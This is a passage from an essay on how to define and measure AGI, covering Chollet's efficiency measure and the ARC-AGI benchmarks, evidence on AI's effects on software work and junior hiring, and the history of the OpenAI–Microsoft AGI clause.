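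The full formula applies this ratio only to training that brings the system up to a chosen level of skill. For each task, it averages over the possible courses of such training, weighted by how likely each is. It then averages over all the tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. For general intelligence, Chollet wanted to use the tasks that humans can learn. He thought a comparison across all possible environments was pointless, since human intelligence is itself specialised for human problems.

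Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and both programs start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, while the other needs 2.9 because it keeps failing to learn from its games.

| | Skill reached | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Same | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 |
| Slow learner | Same | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2 |

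An opponent could not tell the two programs apart by how they play cards, but the first is ten times as intelligent as the second by Chollet's measure. In practice the gap could be wider, because a program that has seen more games usually needs to generalise less.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's, because he measures information by the length of the shortest program. He needed a test to stand in for the formula, so in the same paper he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

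### Solving a puzzle

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The example below is invented and much smaller than most real tasks, whose grids can be up to 30 cells wide. R is red, B is blue, G is grey and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
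. R . .    . . . .     R . . B    . . . .     . B R .    ?
. . . .    . . . .     . . . .    R . . .     . . . .
. . . B -> . . . .     G . . . -> G . . .     . G R . ->
. . . .    . R . B     . . . .    . . . B     . . . .
```

In the first example, both coloured squares end up at the bottom of their columns, which suggests that squares fall. In the second, blue falls to the bottom, but grey stays where it is and red stops on top of it. The improved rule is that red and blue squares fall until something stops them, and grey squares are fixed.

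In the test grid, the blue square therefore drops one row and lands on the grey one. The third column has two red squares, a case that neither example covers. Most people will assume the lower square falls to the bottom and the upper one lands on it, because solid objects don't pass through each other. The answer, from top to bottom, is an empty row, then ". B . .", ". G R .", and ". . R .".

That assumption about solid objects is one of the priors that Chollet allows. Psychologists call such early-developing ideas core knowledge, which also includes basic geometry and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. Every solver is supposed to start with the same priors and get the same two or three examples, so that differences in the results reflect the ability to generalise. ARC-AGI-1 therefore measures efficiency only indirectly, by trying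 to hold the denominator of Chollet's ratio constant and counting how many puzzles the solver gets right.

This works only if developers can't supply extra experience in advance, and they eventually found ways to do so. Cognizant, a technology company, trained a very small model from scratch on only ARC data. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after about four hours of training and testing on a single chip. The model presumably can't do much else. The engineering is impressive, but the model gained its skill through heavy practice on ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed the test to resist.

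### From puzzles to games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and an annual competition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the current version, recounts the early results. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering.

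ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a typical puzzle requires several rules at once and takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. In December 2026 four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

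The foundation suspects that training data explains some of the progress on both versions. ARC puzzles represent each colour by a number. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think attempted some, its reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour or mentioned ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, whether or not anyone has deliberately done so.

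ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes click on a cell. The games have no instructions, so the player must discover what the keys do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, to limit how much practising on the public ones helps.

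This version does measure efficiency. It counts the moves that a player needs on first seeing a level, including the moves spent finding out how the game works. Reasoning between moves is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Squaring makes the penalty for trial and error severe, since a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each, an AI system might do as follows:

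| Level | Weight | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 |

The weighted total is 9.1 out of 15, or about 61%. The system could not have scored more than 67% without finishing the last level, however well it played the first four. The final result is the average score over all the games.

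A move count starts when the game begins, so it leaves out everything the system learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula includes. The foundation relies on the games being novel to limit this problem. For example, its designers check whether one short program could solve two of the games, which would suggest that the games are too similar. Earlier practice shouldn't help much if the hidden games are unlike anything in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to confirm this.

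Researchers also disagree about which skill the games test. *ARC-AGI-3* presents them as a test of reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contends that perception, rather than planning, determines the results. A model that receives the screen as thousands of numbers may miss a shape that any person would see. But the foundation found that the right supporting software could raise the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one game from zero to 97% without a change in the input format.

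### The humans in the comparison

The foundation's slogan for all three versions is that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, but the evidence for it has varied. For ARC-AGI-1, the sample was only two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and that between them they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public. Two to ten of them tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two had solved.

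For ARC-AGI-3, it paid nearly 500 people $115 to $140 each to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they completed. About ten people tried each game. Chollet, posting as Francois on Hacker News, said that many of the participants were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts that other benchmarks use.

The foundation again kept a game if at least two people finished it. At launch, each level compared a machine with the second-best player and gave no extra credit for doing better, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player and introduced the 115% maximum, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard.

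Most people who try a game described as "solvable by humans" may fail to finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. The median used as the standard also includes only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't lower it.

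OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. A forum user, momom2, went further and called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis to get the desired result. That seems too harsh, because the foundation published its rules and data, and the best models scored below 1% in March 2026, far behind both the average tester and the baseline. But ordinary people score well below 100%, so a machine doesn't need 100% to learn these games as well as most people do.

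### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, up from 0.4% for the company's previous model. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this result both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

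ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures, which come from the same set of 55 private games. With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The foundation tested Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

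| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

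With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote its notes on the games in a compact shorthand that it made up as it went along, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

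The argument over the harness began before Astra. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it uses these changed settings in its own products.

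The foundation originally objected to harnesses because engineers can build their own understanding of the games into the software. A harness built by a team at Duke University was good evidence for this, since it took Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97% on one game but left it at zero on another. But this objection does not apply to the adapter, which contains no strategies for playing games. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

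ARC Prize has a better argument for the Standard harness: it treats every provider alike, and a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and a system that understood its situation would write down whatever it would need later, much as people leave notes for a colleague on the next shift.

The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing models from different companies. Much of the press misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made that comparison itself, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because people at the testing centre could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

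The choice of harness affects the comparison with people less than the gap suggests. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is roughly right, and people do worse on the private games, Astra beat the average tester with either harness.

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably still object to the adapter, since they regard long inputs as a way of hiding a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would object less because they test whole systems, although they want people and machines to have the same tools.

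Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game that a human tester attempted. Chollet's formula counts information, not money, so this difference doesn't affect Astra's efficiency in his sense, but it would matter to an employer.

The foundation announced further results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
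|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If these figures are correct, the argument is partly settled in practice, because Claude Fable 5.2 does well on the Standard harness too. The best entry in the foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 competition, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, which is remarkable because entries have to run offline on a single graphics chip. The score is also another reason for caution, because teams build their entries for this one test, and a system evidently doesn't need to be good at anything else to score above 70%.

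### Passing the test without being AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as a possible early warning. A month later, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI", and presented its human data as evidence. By September the gap between humans and AI in that data had closed, at least with the adapter. The foundation called Astra a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

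To critics, the foundation seems to keep changing the standard for AGI. AI systems have now passed Chollet's tests one after another, but each time the field has not agreed that AGI has arrived, and the foundation has built a harder test. It's fair to ask why failing these tests counted against a system if passing them was never going to count in its favor.

The definition covers "any skill", so no finite set of games can establish that a system meets it, but one skill that people learn easily and the system can't learn is enough to refute the claim. A low score can therefore show that a system isn't an AGI, while a high score only removes one piece of evidence against it. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It says the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The technical paper calls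 the gap between AI and people a "moving target" by definition.

In December 2024, when he announced o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

This criterion is sensible and avoids relying on any single benchmark, but it is hard to use as an operational definition because no observation would settle whether it has been met. If designers spend a year looking for such a task and fail, there may be none to find, or they may not have been imaginative enough. Somebody has to decide when to stop looking, and a foundation that exists to build these tests is not an obviously neutral judge. The criterion also doesn't specify how many people must find a task easy. For ARC-AGI-3, at least two out of about ten was enough, which is a generous reading of "easy".

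The plans for the next version make this problem more pressing. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. Most people would rarely invent anything impressive in 20 minutes at a testing centre. The designers may well find small acts of invention that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. If they can't, and the new test is hard for most people too, a low score would no longer show that a system falls short of ordinary human learning.

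## Why good test results and job replacement can come apart

A system could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games as quickly as any person and not take anybody's job. Software could also take over most paid work even if no single program could learn anything new.

### Most paid work without general intelligence

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 occupations, the 100 largest account for 70% of all wages. Companies build a separate program for each of these 100, because each has enough customers to repay the cost. Nobody builds one for smaller occupations such as organ tuning. Together, the programs outperform people at work that earns 70% of all wages, which satisfies one natural reading of OpenAI's charter. But none of them could learn a 101st occupation, so each would fail a cognitive test.

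MIRI's "Kludge AI" was a bundle of narrow tools. Development costs make such a bundle a more plausible way to automate most work than all of it. A developer of narrow tools has good reason to stop after automating the large occupations, while a general system could, at little extra cost, learn a job that employs 200 people. A definition that requires automating every occupation therefore comes much closer to requiring general intelligence than one that requires automating most work.

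A system can also be important without being general. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system might change the world by being amazing at scientific research but still be unable to do most other jobs.

### Every human ability and few jobs

A program could get full marks on all ten of the abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues and still not replace the pharmacist at a small pharmacy. It has no hands to take boxes off a shelf. The law may require a licensed pharmacist to approve each prescription, and some customers would rather ask a person about side effects. The program also wouldn't know that one local doctor always forgets to write down the dose, which the staff learned years ago. It might cost $90 an hour to run when a pharmacist costs $60.

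Only some of these obstacles are shortcomings of the program. Lacking a body is one, at least if AGI has to include physical work. The missing context should matter less after a few months if the program can learn as people do. Better software would not change the law and might not change customers' minds. Whether cost is an obstacle depends partly on how efficient the program is and partly on what pharmacists earn.

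Todd interprets OpenAI's definition to mean that, for almost any job, you would prefer to hire an AI over a human. On that reading, all five obstacles count against an AI meeting the definition, because each is a reason to prefer the human. His own milestone, an AI that does most important remote work, excludes tasks that people value partly because a human does them, such as some art. That exception could be large if it also covered therapists, teachers and priests.

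### The hour that AI cannot speed up

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI may speed up some tasks in a bundle and leave the rest alone. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them go ten times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 0.9, but the tenth still takes an hour, so the job takes 1.9 hours. It goes about five times faster rather than ten, and it still needs a worker. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*:

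new time = old time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Making the AI ten times faster again would only cut the job from 1.9 hours to 1.09, because the AI speeds up nine of the original ten hours of work and leaves the other hour unchanged.

A job that still needs workers may need fewer of them. A firm with 100 people doing these jobs could now do the same amount of work with 19 and lay off the other 81. But if lower prices brought in about five times as many orders, it would need all 100 again. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how demand responds.

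### A 98% success rate

Reliability is a separate problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the system completes the task with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. To complete it 98% of the time, the system would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. That means making about one-twentieth as many mistakes, even though the difference looks small on a benchmark.

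In real work, a mistake often doesn't ruin the task, because a competent worker notices and fixes it. If the system corrected half of its errors, it would complete about 82% of the tasks.

But somebody still has to check every result, as in the GDPval calculation. Return to the ten-hour job and suppose that the tenth hour consists of checking the AI's work. A third of the time, the checker finds a mistake and does the nine hours of work by hand. The average time is then:

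0.9 + 1 + (0.33 × 9) ≈ 4.9 hours

With AI, the job gets done only about twice as fast, even though the AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and gets 98% of the steps right.

### From code to finished software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that complete an assigned task on their own.

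Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because the keenest programmers may adopt new tools first and some apparent non-users may be using AI privately. So the researchers matched each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce spurious gains.

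Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous ones brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
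| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. The elasticity of substitution measures how far extra code can make up for scarce human effort. At zero, it can't make up for any, while above one, unlimited code would allow unlimited output. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so code and human effort mostly have to increase together.

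If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

(*θ* × *A*^(−3) + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

Here *θ* is how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, so 1% more code would produce about 0.5% more finished work. Twice as much code then produces 21% more finished work, and ten times as much produces 26% more. Even an infinite amount would produce only 26% more. This calculation leaves out the time developers would move from writing to reviewing, so the real limit should be higher.

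Counting releases may also understate the benefit, because a team that puts three times as many improvements into each monthly update still has the same number of releases.

Demirer and colleagues partly answer this objection with evidence from app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less elsewhere. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which doesn't need to attract an audience.

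### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests each engineer got merged into the company's code. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

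The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, although they argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

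Developers don't seem to have reached the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the numbers of new features and routine changes both rose. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the additional code.

The bottleneck turned out to be code review. The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

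| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the AI reviewers are competent, the company has automated part of the bottleneck; otherwise, it has hidden the problem by checking less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the reviewers are competent. However, reversals are a crude measure of quality and miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

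Nothing in these figures suggests that the company needed fewer programmers. Total output grew by a factor of 3.1 and output per active developer by 2.09, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some were probably managers, whose output rose more than anyone else's. Spending on one of the company's main AI tools also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. That is small compared with a programmer's salary, but spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months.

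He and colleagues think their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use. Even there, the work changed a great deal before any evidence of replacement appeared.

### Young workers and remote work

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, payrolls should show it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could help with or take over. They could therefore compare a rough forecast of what AI could do with what employers did.

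Across all ages, the forecast has so far predicted little about employment. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI, although they cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI tools.

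For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, 100 jobs would have become 110, but they became 89, or 19% fewer. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

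The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment has been flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing textbook knowledge than knowledge gained through experience, which would make recent graduates easier to replace than experienced workers.

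But they describe these results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT existed.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. A new employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so employers may prefer someone who already knows the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

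When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI exposure alone, a large increase (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. An equally large increase in suitability for remote work predicted about the same fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms advertising remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers.

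A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion. It attributed nearly two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, and little of it to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Young and unemployed?* (2026). The researchers also studied a large technology company that hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring younger workers when they reopened. This is useful evidence because the return to the office was unrelated to what AI could do.

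However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, and the gap has kept widening. *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) reviews further evidence on both sides. One study used Census Bureau records to compare graduates by degree subject. After late 2022, initial employment among graduates in the tenth of subjects most exposed to AI fell by about five percentage points relative to less exposed subjects, and their initial earnings fell by about 13%. But a study of young workers in Finland found no systematic displacement by AI. Employment has also fallen among young Americans without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI.

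The two explanations, AI and remote work, may be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. Assignments once discussed across a desk became written requests with files attached, which is also what an AI agent needs. If that is right, separating the effects of AI from those of remote work will be difficult even with perfect data.

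Remote work probably accounts for a substantial part of the fall in junior hiring, and AI's share is unsettled. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, a change in hiring for one age group in some occupations would be far from evidence that AI can do most economically valuable work.

### Work that AI could do and work that it does

A work-based definition must specify whether AGI means that AI could do the work or that it already does. Aguilera Briones shows why this matters by examining the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found support for the claim only under a definition based on task performance. He could neither confirm nor reject it under economic definitions, which require evidence that AI is replacing labour.

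If AGI means AI that *could* do the work, it is hard to verify that a system qualifies before anyone deploys it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more. A one-month trial would have missed most of the benefit, and also the review problem, which became serious only once AI was writing a large share of the code.

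If AGI means that AI *does* the work, the verdict depends on facts about the economy as well as the system. Suppose a program can do bookkeeping as well as a person and costs $15 for each hour of human work that it replaces:

| Country | Bookkeeper's hourly wage | Does the law allow the program to do the work? | Do firms switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $6 | Yes | No |
| C | $30 | No | No |

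The program is identical in all three countries, but it has automated bookkeeping only in country A. Even there, if the unemployed bookkeepers offered to work for $12 an hour, some firms would hire them back, and the program would appear to have become less capable. Custom could also make it appear less capable, since firms in a fourth country might keep their bookkeepers out of loyalty.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by judging capability rather than deployment, but they still had to find a way to verify it. A reasonable compromise is to observe a sample of employers under specified conditions. For example, a definition could count a job as automatable if most firms that tried a system for a year, at a stated price and with legal permission, no longer needed people to do that job. This would keep wages and laws from deciding the result while still testing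 the system with real customers and colleagues. However, such a trial would be slow and expensive, and a better model would probably be available by the time it ended.

Defenders of work-based definitions have a good reason to insist on this kind of evidence, because real jobs reveal problems nobody thought to test for. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older projects, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, a benchmark of small, tidy programs would not have shown the difference.

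Todd also doubts that a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. He wrote early in 2026 that AI systems were worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or managing a vending machine while somebody tried to scam them. A supporter of cognitive definitions could add tests for planning and for dealing with dishonest people, but designers often learn which tests to add only after a system has failed at real work.

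Supporters of cognitive definitions can reply that employment statistics arrive too late. The delay might not matter much if AI replaced workers gradually, but Todd expects that AI could automate its own research and development before it can do most other jobs. AI progress might then speed up greatly while accountants and lawyers still had their jobs. A government that waited for unemployment to rise would have very little time to respond.

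This is a strong argument for testing systems before employers adopt them, but not necessarily for using cognitive tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can also be used before adoption, and their tasks look much more like jobs. An ability profile, however, can suggest why a system fails. If a model can't form lasting memories, it will struggle in every job that depends on months of experience with the same clients, and one improvement to its memory could affect all of those jobs at once. Somebody who knew only which jobs the model had failed at might not predict that.

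But an early warning is useful only if people know what it predicts. Nobody has yet established how many jobs a given rise on an ability scale would replace, or how long employers take to respond. Four months after GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, American payrolls still showed no widespread job losses, though the score may still have been an early sign of changes that take years.

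## Who gets to declare that AGI has arrived

Between 2019 and 2026, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. The two companies needed a way to decide whether that had happened, and they had opposite interests in the answer.

### The Microsoft clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's public wording from July 2019. That month, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse. OpenAI's charter contained the only public definition of AGI, and OpenAI later stated on its website that the board of its non-profit parent would decide whether AGI had been achieved.

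A few OpenAI directors could therefore take away Microsoft's rights by deciding that a product met the charter's one-sentence definition of AGI. Willison quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined the board paying investors their capped return, dismissing them, and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity, while the investors complained that they had no legal recourse.

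In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the threshold is known from press reports.

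The $100 billion profit threshold makes good sense as a repayment condition but little as a test of intelligence. It meant roughly that OpenAI could not use AGI to end its obligations to investors until it was able to pay them everything it owed. The word "ability" still left room for argument. A system might be able to earn $100 billion in principle but never do so because a competitor cut its prices, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast of profits instead of actual accounts.

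In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would remain the only one offering OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and according to the newsletter Tech Trenches these payments would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI.

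The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had made. OpenAI could therefore have built something that every expert regarded as AGI and avoided review by not declaring it. The announcement didn't name the experts or the definition they would use. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. So a contractual definition existed, but outsiders didn't know whether it was still the one based on profits.

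The question lost its importance two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

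| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What the declaration would do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | End Microsoft's commercial rights | OpenAI's public statements |
| 2023 | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion | The same, but only when investors could expect full payment | Press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | End Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of revenue | OpenAI's statement, and a newsletter for the revenue share |
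| April 2026 | Anybody | Nothing, under the published terms | OpenAI's statement |

Both companies gained from the last change. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration would stop its payments, and OpenAI got out of the exclusive arrangement without having to prove anything to a panel. OpenAI could also talk about AGI more freely. Before April, if its president, Brockman, had said that AGI had arrived, the remark would have immediately raised a question about Microsoft's rights. He made such a remark 129 days after the new terms came out. Tech Trenches, which counted the days, concedes that the order of events doesn't establish a motive.

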